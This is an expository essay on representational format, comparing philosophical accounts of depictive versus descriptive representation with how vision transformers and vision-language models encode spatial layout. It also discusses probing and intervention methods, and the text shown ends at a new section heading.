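# Depictive and spatial format in the internal representations of vision models

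## What representational format is, and how a vision model stores an image

Representational format is the structure by which a representation carries its content. A city map and written directions can both show where the station is, but they are structured differently, and some tasks are much easier with the map. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1970s over the format of human mental images. The dispute now extends to vision models, which are neural networks that take images as input to label them, search them or answer questions about them. Such a network converts an image into activations (the numbers its layers compute for that input), and researchers can often recover the locations of objects in the image from those numbers. It is harder to determine whether the activations represent the scene as a picture would.

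### Content, vehicle and format

Suppose a ball rests on a box. One person draws a circle touching the top edge of a square, and another writes "the ball is on the box". In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo distinguish a representation's content, vehicle and format. The content is what the representation is about. The drawing and the sentence share at least some content, since both are about a ball resting on a box. The vehicle is the physical state that carries the content, such as pencil marks, written letters, voltages in a computer or neural activity in a brain. It includes only the properties that a reader or system responds to. On a paper map, these are the printed shapes and colours, not the kind of paper. Format concerns how the vehicle's structure represents the content.

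In the drawing, the upper half of the circle stands for the upper half of the ball, and the gap between the circle and the corner of the square stands for a gap in the scene. The parts of a sentence work differently. Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) give the example of a mental image of a car, whose rear portion represents the rear of the car, whereas the word "my" in "my car" represents no part of the car. They add that a depiction of a shape must include its size and orientation. Someone drawing the ball has to choose its size and its position along the top of the box, while someone describing it in a sentence can leave both unspecified.

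A list of coordinates, such as "ball (12, 30), box (12, 10)", is in the same category as the sentence. It gives exact positions, but in symbols. If the ball moves up by ten units, one digit changes, but the marks on the page stay the same distance apart.

Kirby and Kosslyn (1990), in *Thinking Visually*, point out that a depiction makes available spatial relations that nobody thought to record. For example, someone who pictures a capital A can report that the enclosed space is a triangle, whereas a stored list of the letter's properties would provide that fact only if it had already been included. Format can also explain behaviour that content and vehicle do not. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo discuss the philosopher Elisabeth Camp's hypothesis about female baboons, which keep track of rank both between families and within them. When one animal rises in rank, its relations to all the others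 change together. Moving one branch of a tree diagram likewise changes every relation at once, whereas a store of sentences would need a separate correction for each pair.

Depictive formats are also called iconic, pictorial, image-like or analog, and descriptive formats are also called propositional, discursive, symbolic or language-like, though some writers distinguish iconic from analog. Philosophers disagree about what fixes a format. Some look to the kind of content, others to the properties of the vehicle, and others to the mapping between the two. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo identify format with the values that the parts of a vehicle can take and the ways in which those values constrain one another. On this view, the physical location of the parts matters only if the system's processing depends on it. For example, place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal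 occupies a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots do not lie side by side in the tissue, but they do tend to activate one another. Whether such relations can play the role of spatial distance is contested. The same question arises for every neural network, since one can tell almost nothing about a number's role from its physical location in a computer's memory.

Researchers who study the internals of neural networks often conflate content, which is what a network represents, with vehicle, which is the part of the network that represents it. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* traces this to the word "feature", which researchers use sometimes for a property of the image, such as a dog's floppy ear, and sometimes for the neuron or direction in activation space that responds to it. Format is a third matter, namely how the vehicle represents the content, and it remains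 an open question even after someone has located the exact activations that carry "ball above box".

### The debate over mental imagery

The modern argument about format began with experiments on people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, Roger Shepard and his students published demonstrations from 1971 onward that people seem to rotate mental images, and the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn soon reported that people take longer to scan between points further apart in an imagined scene. Both thought the results suggested that mental images themselves have spatial properties. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked the idea of inner pictures in 1973. He thought it required an inner viewer, and proposed that mental images are more like structured descriptions.

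Kosslyn replied with a computational theory. Kosslyn and colleagues compared a mental image to the display that a computer program generates on a screen from stored data. The stored data can be abstract, but the display is spatial, and other processes inspect it and classify what it shows. They called such images quasi-pictorial because they depict things but lack some properties of pictures, such as being able to hang on a wall. In one of their experiments, people memorised a map of an imaginary island with seven objects on it, pictured the map, focused on one object and then looked for another. They took longer when the objects were farther apart. Distance had no effect on response times in a second group, who also pictured the map but could answer without consulting the image.

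Pylyshyn accepted the timings but disputed what they show. He argued that people told to scan an image use what they know about looking at real scenes and reproduce the time it would take. In *Mental imagery*, Pylyshyn (2002) describes a box that emits long and short pulses in a regular pattern. The pulses are Morse code for English words, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule that puts i before e except after c. An engineer couldn't infer the box's wiring from this pattern, because it depends on what the pulses represent. His "null hypothesis" is that thinking in images uses the same forms of representation as other thinking and differs only in being about how things look.

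The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a formal argument, published by John Anderson in 1978, that pictorial and propositional theories fit the same data. The argument depends on freedom to adjust auxiliary assumptions, including those about the processes that operate on a representation, and most observers came to think it less damaging than it first appeared. Still, it is a reason to pair any claim about format with a claim about what reads the representation and how. Kosslyn later turned to evidence from the brain, especially areas of visual cortex that preserve the layout of the visual field, and in 1994 he declared the debate won. The encyclopedia treats it as unresolved. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), a study of imagery tasks in language models, takes the debate to have gone largely to the pictorial side, but it relies on an article that Kosslyn co-wrote.

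*Perspective-Taking*, an article on how people adopt another's viewpoint, says the dispute was prominent because it concerned the nature of representation, not just particular findings about reaction times. The question also has practical stakes for vision models. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) observes that most studies of spatial reasoning in large models do not examine internal representations, and argues that this makes it harder to judge the models' robustness, interpret them and compare them with biological cognition.

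### From pixels to feature maps

A digital image enters a vision model as an array of numbers with a height, a width and usually three channels, for red, green and blue. An image of 336 × 336 pixels is 338,688 numbers, each with a row, a column and a channel as its address. The addresses preserve the layout of the picture in that adjacent pixels have adjacent row or column numbers. Pylyshyn objected that an array looks spatial only because people choose to print it as a grid, so whether the format is spatial depends largely on how the network uses the addresses.

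In a convolutional network, it uses them at every step. A convolutional layer contains filters, each of which is a small block of weights, say three rows by three columns by the number of channels. The layer places a filter over one part of the array, multiplies each number by the weight on top of it, adds up the products and writes the sum into the matching cell of a new grid. Then it moves the filter along and repeats. In symbols, the cell in row *i* and column *j* of the new grid receives

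$$y_{ij} = b + \sum_{u,v,c} w_{uvc}\, x_{i+u,\; j+v,\; c}$$

where *x* is the input array, *w* the filter's weights and *b* a constant. The grid that one filter produces is a feature map. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 of them, which together form another array of height, width and channels for the next layer to work on. Because the same weights apply everywhere, moving the ball to the right in the image moves the response to it to the right in the feature map, apart from effects at the borders and from steps that skip cells. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, note that convolutional networks have this property, along with locality and two-dimensional neighbourhoods, built into each layer.

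### Patch tokens and pooled embeddings

The same paper introduced the vision transformer, which builds in much less. It cuts an image of height *H* and width *W* into *N* = *HW*/*P*² square patches of *P* × *P* pixels. A 336 × 336 image cut into 14 × 14 patches, for example, gives a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, which the model multiplies by a learned matrix to produce a fixed-length vector called the patch token. This vector has 1,024 components in the "Large" model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers that alternate between self-attention and a small network applied to each token separately. Self-attention gives each token a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the image, however far away, with weights that depend on how well the tokens' vectors match.

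Self-attention ignores order on its own. Shuffling the patches shuffles the output tokens in the same way but leaves them otherwise unchanged. The model needs a position embedding, a signal that marks each token's place. Dosovitskiy and colleagues add to each token a learned vector for its slot in a one-dimensional sequence. At the start of training these vectors contain no information about rows and columns, so the network has to learn from data that, in a grid 24 patches wide, the twenty-fifth patch lies directly under the first. They also tried two-dimensional position embeddings and saw no significant gain. Newer models often use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position, so that the match between two tokens reflects the offset between them. The encoder described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025)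 uses two-dimensional rotary embeddings together with added position vectors.

At the first layer, a patch token is roughly a record of its patch. *ConvCue* (2026) notes that after several rounds of attention, a token still corresponds to a location in the image but may also encode context from elsewhere. A token from the empty background can therefore contain information about the ball.

Many uses of a vision model require a single vector that summarises the whole image, called a pooled embedding. Dosovitskiy and colleagues add an extra token, which belongs to no patch, to the start of the sequence and use its final state as the pooled embedding. Other models average the patch tokens. Both methods discard the grid, so if a pooled embedding still contains the position of the ball, it does so without a separate slot for each location.

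### From the vision encoder to the language model

A vision-language model joins such an encoder to a language model, so that a user can ask in words which side of the box the ball is on. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that researchers have studied closely, is a simple example. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how it connects a vision transformer from CLIP, a system trained to match images with captions, to the language model Vicuna. The connection is a projection, a two-layer network that converts the encoder's vectors into vectors the language model accepts. According to *Script* (2025), a 336-pixel image becomes 576 visual tokens, which enter the language model's input alongside the tokens of the user's question.

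Other models shrink the grid before passing it to the language model. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 divides an 896-pixel image into a 64 × 64 grid of patches and averages neighbouring ones to form a 16 × 16 grid. The language model therefore receives 256 tokens, each covering a block of 56 × 56 pixels. Qwen3-VL merges every 2 × 2 group of features into one token. It also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. *Parameter Efficient Multimodal Instruction Tuning for Romanian Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.2 Vision instead connects the text to the image representations through extra attention layers, one after every four ordinary layers of the language model.

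LLaVA-1.5 and similar models pass the grid to the language model as a sequence, row by row. A patch's right-hand neighbour is usually the next token, while the neighbour below comes 24 tokens later. A language model that numbers its tokens in a single line gets no direct signal that both neighbours are equally close to the patch in the image. Qwen3-VL provides that signal by giving visual tokens separate height and width coordinates inside the language model as well.

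### Probes and interchange interventions

Researchers mostly use two kinds of experiment to find out what activations represent. The first is the probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts a property of the input, such as the position of a ball, from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network on many images in which the ball's position is known, records the activations at some layer without altering the network, fits the probe on part of the data and tests it on the rest. Dosovitskiy and colleagues use a linear regression from frozen activations to class labels as a quick measure of a model's quality. Success shows that the layer contains the information in a form that this sort of probe can extract. Researchers prefer linear probes because a large probe may compute much of the answer itself, but a linear probe can fail when the information is present in a form that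 a linear function can't extract. Success doesn't show that the network uses the information. It also doesn't reveal the format, because a linear probe can read the same property from very different representations. Suppose a feature map has a 1 in the cell where the ball is and 0 everywhere else. A linear probe can find the ball's column by multiplying each cell by its column number and adding the results. If a single activation already holds the column number, a linear probe can simply copy it. The probe scores perfectly in both cases, although the first representation has a place for every location in the image and the second is one entry in a list.

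An interchange intervention tests whether a model uses the information at a particular site, such as a layer, a token, or a direction in the token's vector. The researcher runs the model with the same question on two images, one with the ball to the left of the box and one with it to the right, and replaces the site's activations in the first run with those from the second. If the answer switches from "left" to "right", it depends on something at that site. The images should match in everything except position, because the copied activations may carry over other differences between them. The resulting mixture of activations may also be one that never occurs in normal operation. If the answer stays the same, another site may hold the same information. A switched answer alone doesn't reveal the format, since swapping a pair of coordinates would change the answer just as swapping a map would.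 The method provides evidence about format only when it tests a prediction about parts of the image, such as that replacing the tokens from one region will change the model's answers about that region but not about the rest.

Interventions can also strengthen a signal instead of replacing it. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) amplified the spatial information from the vision encoder across all image tokens, which corrected mistakes about which object was where in natural photographs. This is good evidence that the models use that information. The study also found the information spread over background tokens as well as the objects' own tokens. If the token grid were simply a picture, we would expect to find it only in the objects' tokens.

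So layout may be recoverable from activations that are not depictive, and the layout information in them may even guide the model's answers. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025), for example, a vision-language model received an image of six objects in a 2 × 3 array and a caption that described five of them, and had to describe the sixth. At the last token of the caption, around the nineteenth and twentieth layers of the language model, the activations separated cleanly by the undescribed object's position along the two directions in which they varied most. A plot of these activations over many images may look like a map of the array, but each image contributes only one point. That point represents the vector at a single text token, and the finding does not identify any part of the vector that stands for a part of the scene.

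## Criteria for calling a representation depictive

Kosslyn defines a representation's format as depictive if each portion of the representation stands for a portion of the object or scene, and the distances among these portions preserve the distances among the corresponding portions of the object or scene. Philosophers have since refined this definition or replaced it with other criteria. All the proposals count a photograph as depictive and a sentence as not depictive, but they classify thermometers, seating charts and arrays whose entries each blend information from many places differently. Such arrays are common in neural networks.

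### Kosslyn's conditions in formal terms

Let *V* be the set of a vehicle's parts and *S* the set of regions in a scene. An assignment ρ pairs each part *v* with the region ρ(*v*) that it stands for. A bare pairing is too easy to come by, since anyone can draw up a list that matches activations to places. A reasonable minimum is that the state of *v* changes with what is in ρ(*v*) and does not change with what is elsewhere. The distance condition then requires a distance $d_V$ on the parts such that, for any parts *a*, *b*, *c* and *e*,

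$$d_S(\rho(a),\rho(b)) < d_S(\rho(c),\rho(e)) \;\Rightarrow\; d_V(a,b) < d_V(c,e)$$

where $d_S$ is distance in the scene. If two regions lie closer together than two others, so must the parts that stand for them. This version preserves only the order of distances, so the scale of the representation doesn't matter. A fisheye photograph, which squeezes the edges of a scene, can break the order for widely separated pairs, and for such cases one might require it only among nearby parts.

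The formula is informative only if $d_V$ is defined independently of how parts are assigned to regions. Otherwise, one could define the distance between two parts as the distance between their regions, and any assignment that sends different parts to different regions would satisfy the condition. For a drawing on paper, the distance can be measured with a ruler. For an array inside a computer, it would have to come from how the system processes the entries, and whether that makes it a real property of the array is disputed.

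Another possible test is Kosslyn's point that a depiction, unlike a description, must include size and orientation. In *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum*, the philosopher Gabriel Greenberg (2022) offers a reason for this requirement: a point added to a space with distances must lie at some distance from every point already there. An event added to a timeline, for example, falls at a definite interval from all the others. In a diagram of letters joined by arrows that mean "earlier than", by contrast, one can add the event with a single arrow and leave its other relations open.

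The test has limits because pictures can leave visible properties open. The philosopher Ned Block sketched a beaker in a way that shows how wide the column of liquid is, but not how long it is or how its surface tilts. He calls the assumption that pictures must specify every visible property the photographic fallacy. The test is safer as a claim that the parts a depiction does have must all have positions relative to one another.

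The parts condition also has problems. Block (2023), in *The Border between Seeing and Thinking*, observes that Kosslyn's definitions tend to require every part of a depiction to stand for something. But newspapers print an orange object as a mass of red and yellow dots, and no single dot represents anything. Block's early repair was to require only that at least one part stand for part of the scene. Descriptions can also meet this weaker condition, since the words "the ball" stand for part of a scene, so nearly all of the distinction between depictions and descriptions then rests on the distance condition. A better repair limits the parts condition to parts that carry meaning. In *Perceptual Pluralism*, the philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn allows that an icon has smallest meaningful parts, such as the pixels of some photographs, below which the condition no longer applies.

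Quilty-Dunn also denies that icons must preserve distance. In a photograph taken straight down from the rim of the Grand Canyon, two neighbouring spots may show the ground at the photographer's feet and the canyon floor. These places are far apart in depth but lie in nearly the same direction from the camera, and the photograph does preserve distances across the field of view. Anyone who calls a representation depictive therefore has to say which distances it preserves. For most tests on vision models, the natural choice is distance in the input image. Quilty-Dunn also gives the example of a pie chart, where parts of a slice stand for parts of a population but the distances between them represent nothing. Kosslyn's definition excludes the chart, which is the right result if the question is about layout.

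### The parts principle and holism

Jerry Fodor made the relation between parts into a general principle about icons, the philosophers' usual term for picture-like representations. *Mapping the Visual Icon* (Clarke, 2021) distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of this principle. On the weak reading, parts of the representation stand for parts of the scene, and structural relations among the parts of the representation stand for structural relations among the parts of the scene. The strong reading comes from Fodor, who wrote that if P is a picture of X, "parts of P are pictures of parts of X". Each part must then itself be a picture, with parts that stand for still smaller parts of the scene, down to the smallest meaningful units.

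A seating chart satisfies only the weak reading. The names are arranged like the students in the room, but no part of the name "Mariam" stands for a part of Mariam. The chart also meets Kosslyn's two conditions. Similarly, a network's grid can be depictive about layout even when it seems to contain something more like labels than patches of a picture.

Fodor added that a picture has no canonical decomposition, meaning no single correct way to divide it into parts. Any piece cut from a photograph still shows part of the scene, whereas a sentence has to be cut at particular places, such as between subject and predicate, for the pieces to make sense. Quilty-Dunn puts more weight on a related property, holism, which requires each part of an icon to represent several properties at once. In a photograph of Bob Dylan in a checkered shirt, the part that shows the left side of the collar also shows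 its shape, texture and shade, while the word "checkered" gives only the texture.

According to Clarke, holism follows from the strong reading of the parts principle but not from the weak one. A map might carry the label "red here" without specifying the red region's shape, whereas a picture of the region has to give it some shape. Quilty-Dunn's *Perceptual Pluralism* treats the parts principle and holism as typical marks of a natural kind rather than as a definition. Psychologists will have to characterise that kind through theories of perception and imagery, so it is fair to test both marks against how people see.

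### Visual search and the analogue map

Clarke's evidence against holism comes from the same experiments that made an iconic format seem plausible. People can find an oddball defined by one feature, such as a single red shape among green ones, about as fast and accurately among thirty items as among three. If early vision represented the display as a description, more items would require more symbols, and the search should slow down. A photograph of thirty cats needs no more pixels than a photograph of three, so an iconic format seems to explain why the search stays fast.

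The advantage disappears when a combination of features defines the oddball. If the target is the only line that is both grey and horizontal, among other grey lines and other horizontal ones, extra items always make the search slower and less accurate. Clarke argues that holism predicts the combination should stand out too, since representing an item's colour is supposed to be enough to mark it as odd, and the same part of the icon also represents its orientation. A defender of holism could answer that the process that reads the icon responds to only one feature at a time. But then the reading process, rather than the iconic format, explains the speed of search.

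Illusory conjunctions add to the difficulty. Clarke describes an experiment by Treisman and Schmidt in which people briefly saw three coloured letters, such as a blue T, a green X and a red O, while attending to something else. They often reported wrong pairings, such as a blue O, but were much less likely to report a colour or letter that was absent. In a related study, people combined S shapes with the edges of nearby triangles and saw dollar signs. Such errors make sense if vision records colours and shapes separately and sometimes joins them wrongly, but their frequency is hard to explain if a single part of the representation carries both.

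Defenders of holism reply that it makes separate encoding unlikely, not impossible. Clarke finds this unsatisfying because the same philosophers treat separate storage of colour and shape as evidence that later representations of objects are *not* iconic. They can't consistently excuse the same separation in early vision. If early vision, their best example of an icon, lacks holism, then holism isn't a useful criterion for identifying icons.

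Block uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that holism describes pairs of features and so can't serve as a test for whole representations. Psychologists call two dimensions integral if people can't attend to one without the other, as with height and width, and separable if they can, as with colour and shape. In a memory experiment by Fougnie and Alvarez, people often remembered a triangle's colour without its orientation, or the reverse, but rarely remembered a rectangle's height without its width. A representation of a street sign would therefore be holistic about height and width but not about height and colour.

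Clarke proposes that early vision uses analogue maps, one for each feature, such as redness or edges at a particular angle. Each map is a spatial arrangement of nodes, one per location, and each node holds a value that varies by degree with the map's feature. The proposal drops holism but keeps the spatial arrangement. Two features are more likely to combine wrongly when they are close together in the display, as one would expect if noise shifted their positions within a space. Noise that garbled the symbols in a list of locations would not produce this pattern.

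The evidence for graded nodes comes from visual search. Other theorists, following Anne Treisman, had pictured feature maps as grids of yes-or-no marks. Clarke notes that an oddball must differ enough from its neighbours to stand out, and that search is often asymmetric. For example, a bright item may stand out among dim ones when a dim item among bright ones does not. Both facts fit nodes whose activity grows with the feature. The proposal also fits some findings about mental rotation. People who are good at the task are as fast when the two shapes differ in colour as when their colours match, as though they could rotate a map of edges without the colours. This fit is looser, since many theories allow people to ignore colour.

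A convolutional layer resembles a set of analogue maps because it consists of separate grids over the same locations, with a graded value in each cell. Evidence is still needed about the grid's role in later processing.

The categories *analogue*, *iconic* and *discursive* may also fail to cover every case. *Perceiving Events and the Format of Time* (2026), a conference abstract, uses Clarke's definitions of the three to argue that the brain's code for very short durations fits none of them. In the models it relies on, the set of active neurons changes as time passes. The code is not analogue because nothing in it increases as the interval gets longer. The same neurons also carry the pitch of the sound, so no separate constituent stands for duration as a word would. If this is right, showing that a network's activations aren't depictive does not show that they are descriptive. The abstract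 suggests classifying formats by how a system can extract or decode information from them. That would be a useful addition for neural networks, but it would need to specify which operations count, because one linear probe can often read the same fact from a grid and from a scrambled code.

### Degrees of difference

Block prefers a criterion that doesn't require representations to have parts. It sets three conditions on a family of representations and the properties they represent. Certain differences among the representations must respond to differences in the environment according to their degree. Certain changes in a representation must alter what it represents by an amount that depends on the size of the change. Relations among the properties must also have analogues in relations among the representations. A thermometer meets all three conditions. The criterion also requires that the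 differences *function* to do these things, so a chance correlation between an activation and a temperature isn't enough.

The main argument for dropping the requirement that a representation have parts is that some familiar examples have no parts. Block borrows a case from Christopher Peacocke, in which the firing rate of a neural circuit represents a length of time. A long interval contains shorter ones, but a rate of 50 spikes a second does not contain a rate of 17 spikes a second as a part. Some psychologists proposed that the brain builds up an estimate of number from a stream of pulses, which would give such codes parts. That theory predicts that larger numbers take longer to register, but Wood and Spelke found that people took no longer to encode 16 dots than 4.

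Block finds graded mirroring in the perception of objects as well. When a screen alternates between two pictures of a pair of bars, and the bars' angle differs by 90 degrees between the pictures, viewers see the bars rotate through the angles in between. They see no rotation if depth cues make the bars look like parts of a larger shape instead of separate objects. The intermediate stages suggest that the visual system's states change in step with the rotation they represent.

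The most serious objection, raised by Gross in *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, is that Block thinks people perceive things as faces, speech sounds and objects, but these categories don't seem to come in degrees. One thing isn't "facier" than another. Gross considers several replies. One is that "facier" might sound odd because of how language works, not how perception works. Another is that the criterion might drop degrees and require only that the representations form a space that mirrors the space of what they represent, as speech sounds might occupy places in a space of sounds. But the category *object* doesn't seem to belong to a space of related categories, and if a space with only one member is allowed, words begin to qualify as iconic too.

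The objection matters for Block's thesis that all perception is iconic, but less for spatial layout, since distance, size and angle do come in degrees. The criterion is too broad here because it counts a single number as iconic if it rises as the ball moves right, although that number depicts nothing. Block accepts that iconicity is probably a cluster of several notions, including parts and graded mirroring, so the two criteria need not conflict. However, a claim about depiction has to meet the criterion about parts.

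### Quilty-Dunn's signature properties

In more recent work, Quilty-Dunn, in *Visual Icons*, collects five signature properties that philosophers and scientists have attributed to iconic representations:

- item-richness, or room for many items at once
- feature-richness, or room for many features
- spatiotemporal composition, in which parts combine through their arrangement in space and time
- holistic composition, in which features come together in the same parts
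- analog primitives, or smallest parts that vary by degree

He argues that these cluster in a class of processes he calls scene-based early vision, and he uses the cluster to sketch a theory of what icons are.

On this theory, an icon is a structure that coordinates several analog dimensions. In visual icons, some dimensions are independent, mandatory and non-repeatable, and others are dependent, optional and repeatable. In a photograph, horizontal and vertical position are natural candidates for the independent dimensions, because the picture must have them and each place occurs only once. Brightness and hue depend on place, and they can be repeated or omitted. The same grey can appear at many places, and a black-and-white print has no hue.

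Clarke's evidence from conjunctive search and illusory conjunctions challenges Quilty-Dunn's claim that composition in early vision is holistic. The coordinate theory may be able to explain this evidence. If colour and edge angle are both optional dimensions, each can be tied to a place without being tied to the other, and people can lose track of which colour went with which shape. It is debatable whether such a representation still counts as holistic. Either way, the distinction between optional and required dimensions holds, and it clarifies how a grid differs from a list. A grid has one slot for every place, whether or not anything is there, whereas a list has an entry for every object.

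### Greenberg's semantic rules

Greenberg locates the difference in the rules that connect representations with their contents. Suppose a dial with five settings, from 0 to 180 degrees, shows how many gallons of water are in a tank. Under one system, the number of gallons is the angle divided by 45. Under another, someone has paired angles with volumes by rolling a die, and 90 degrees happens to mean an empty tank and 180 degrees one gallon. Both systems have the same signs and the same possible contents, but a person who has learned what 0 and 45 degrees mean can work out what 90 degrees means only in the first.

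In Greenberg's account, an iconic rule is uniform, meaning that one clause covers every sign, and sign-dependent, meaning that the content is computed from the sign's form. A symbolic rule is itemised, with a separate clause for each sign, and the content it assigns does not depend on the sign's form. The distinction applies separately to the elements of a representation and to their arrangement. A seating chart has symbolic elements in an iconic arrangement. A colour photograph is iconic at both levels, and its arrangement represents the scene by geometrical projection from a viewpoint. Greenberg regards preserved structure and holism as common effects of iconic rules, not as their defining features. The dial, for instance, is iconic but has no parts to which holism could apply.

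Almost any pairing of signs with contents can count as a single rule if the rule may be arbitrarily complicated, so Greenberg requires the relation to be a "natural dependency", like multiplication or projection. The rule must apply in the same way throughout its domain, its result must depend on the sign, and the signs and contents must form natural classes. These restrictions exclude the die, but whether they exclude some complicated formulas is debatable. Greenberg also thinks that a system follows a rule only if its processing mirrors the rule's structure, so we can't tell from the activations alone which rule a network follows. Like Block's criterion, Greenberg's includes some representations that aren't depictive.

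### One scene stored in three ways

Take a scene divided into four rows and four columns. A ball of brightness 9 is in row 2, column 3. Below it, a box of brightness 5 fills rows 3 and 4 of columns 2 and 3, and the background is 0:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&9&0\\0&5&5&0\\0&5&5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first store is this pixel array. The second is a list with one record per object: "ball, row 2, column 3, brightness 9" and "box, rows 3–4, columns 2–3, brightness 5".

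The third store is a mixed array, *z* = *Mx*, where *x* is the sixteen pixels written as a single column and *M* is a 16 × 16 matrix. Every entry of *M* is +1 or −1, with the signs chosen so that any two columns of *M* agree in eight rows and differ in eight. Such matrices exist and are easy to invert, since *x* = *M*ᵀ*z*/16, where *M*ᵀ is *M* with its rows and columns exchanged. The first entry of *z* might be the sum of all the pixels, 29. Another might be the sum of pixel columns 1 and 3 minus the sum of pixel columns 2 and 4, which is 19 − 10 = 9. A linear probe can recover every pixel exactly, yet each entry of *z* depends on all sixteen pixels, so if the ball gets dimmer by one unit, all sixteen entries change by one.

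| Criterion | Pixel array | Object list | Mixed array |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts stand for regions | Yes | Partly: one record per object | No |
| Order of distances preserved | Yes, if addresses supply a distance | No | No |
| Size and orientation unavoidable | Yes | No: a record can omit them | Yes |
| Weak parts principle | Yes, with the same proviso | No | No |
| Strong parts principle | Yes, down to single pixels | No | No |
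| Holism | Yes | No: separate fields | Yes, taken literally |
| Analogue map | Yes, with the same proviso | No | No |
| Degrees mirror degrees | Brightness yes; position only through addresses | Numerals no; magnitudes yes | Brightness yes; position no |
| Five signature properties | All, on a small scale | Lacks spatial and holistic composition | Lacks spatial composition |
| Uniform, sign-dependent rule | Yes | Numerals no; magnitudes yes, for position | Yes, if the mixing counts as natural |

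Several criteria don't distinguish the pixel array from the mixed one. Every setting of the mixed array corresponds to exactly one setting of the pixels, so the mixed array also can't store the box without a size and an orientation. It has no separate field for any property, so it meets the holism criterion as worded. Its rule is also uniform and sign-dependent, because one formula covers every scene. The formula consists only of additions, subtractions and a division, which Greenberg would presumably accept as natural, though it is less clear that he would accept a matrix of 256 random numbers.

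If the two arrays are compared only as lists of sixteen numbers, neither reflects how far the ball moves. Suppose the ball moves to another empty place. In the pixel array, a 9 disappears from one entry and appears in another, whether the ball has moved by one column or by two rows and two columns. In the mixed array, eight entries change by 18, again regardless of distance. The pixel array represents distance better only because its entries have row and column addresses, and only if something in the system uses them.

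Which criteria the object list meets depends on how its coordinates are encoded. If they are numerals such as "2" and "3", nothing about the marks reflects the fact that column 3 lies between columns 2 and 4. If the list instead stores the column as an activation that rises and falls with the ball's position, with 3.0 for column 3, it meets Block's and Greenberg's criteria for position. It still fails Kosslyn's, because no part of it stands for a part of the ball or for the gap between two objects. The same is true of a direction in a network's activations that tracks an object's position.

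The weighted sums that recover the pixels could also count as parts of the mixed array. There are sixteen of them, each computed from the array's sixteen entries and giving the brightness of one place, so on this view the array does have parts that stand for places. It would be arbitrary to rule this out, since researchers routinely treat directions in activation space as units. Whether the sums count depends on what the next layer does. If it computes them and combines neighbouring ones, it is using a picture in an unfamiliar basis. If it determines that the ball is above the box directly from the sixteen entries, the sums exist only in the researcher's analysis. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo's restriction of the vehicle to properties that the system responds to gives the same result.

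### Conditions to check in a network

Graded values and linear decodability are poor evidence of depiction, because the mixed array in the example has both. The example suggests testing instead for parts, locality and distance, which together make up Kosslyn's definition, and for coverage and divisibility. Coverage distinguishes a grid from a list of objects. A picture is also divisible, unlike a grid of labels, but a layer can be depictive about layout without divisibility. Showing that the network uses the structure, and not only the person studying it, requires an experiment.

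1. **Parts:** the researcher specifies the candidate parts in advance, whether grid cells, tokens or directions, and later layers respond to them as units.
2. **Locality:** a change in one region of the image mainly changes the parts assigned to that region.
3. **Distance:** a measure of distance that comes from the network's own processing, and not from the image, ranks pairs of parts in roughly the same order as distances in the image.
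4. **Coverage:** empty regions have parts too, and the number of parts does not grow with the number of objects.
5. **Divisibility:** a group of parts taken alone still carries the layout within its own region.
6. **Use:** replacing or rearranging the parts for one region changes the network's output about that region as predicted, and leaves its output about other regions mostly unchanged.

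## When an array of numbers counts as a space

Kosslyn's distance condition requires a distance between the parts of a representation. For an array in a computer, Kosslyn defined that distance by how programs read and process the entries, and he called the result a functional space. Zenon Pylyshyn argued that such a space explains nothing. He was criticizing the theory of mental images, but his argument would apply equally to the grids of activations in a vision model.

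### Pylyshyn's argument about the matrix

Pylyshyn first explains why a matrix looks spatial. A program refers to each cell by two numbers, which resemble coordinates. One can treat the number of cells between two others as a distance, and empty cells seem to mark empty places. It is then easy to define what it means for three features to lie on a line, or for a program to scan, shift or rotate a pattern.

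Pylyshyn argues that all of this belongs to a way of interpreting the matrix. A program can fetch cell (2, 3) and then cell (40, 7) as easily as it can fetch (2, 3) and then (2, 4). The data structure puts no limits on the order of access, so "adjacent" is just a label that the modeller attaches to some pairs of cells. Similarly, if a model of imagery takes longer to scan between objects that are farther apart, that is because the modeller required it to visit the cells in between, in order. Nobody has to add this requirement to a physical surface, because anything that moves across a table passes through the places in between, and the time it takes is the distance divided by the speed.

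A modeller can add an external rule to any format. Suppose an image consists of sentences about named places, with the names in a list. The modeller can require the program to process every name listed between two places before it moves from one to the other. With a suitable list, this model also predicts longer scanning times for more distant places. Pylyshyn concedes that the model is ad hoc, but he thinks the matrix model is just as ad hoc. If both formats yield the right times only after the modeller adds a rule about what to visit, the rule rather than the format explains the times.

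Pylyshyn argues that either model has a principled basis only when it simulates a real surface, because its rules then copy the behaviour of something that has to obey them. But the theory then claims that images lie on a real surface in the brain, and the explanation depends on that surface. Pylyshyn finds this view in the 1979 paper by Kosslyn and colleagues, which compared images to displays on a cathode-ray tube. He concludes that a theorist can either make an empirical claim about literal space or offer a metaphor, and that functional space is not a third option.

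The philosopher Kim Sterelny had made a related criticism in *The Imagery Debate* (1986), arguing that Kosslyn's model makes the pictorial view intelligible but in doing so removes its power to explain. Sterelny found the idea that neurons might represent things depictively intelligible, though he thought Kosslyn lacked a satisfactory account of depiction.

### Shuffling the cells

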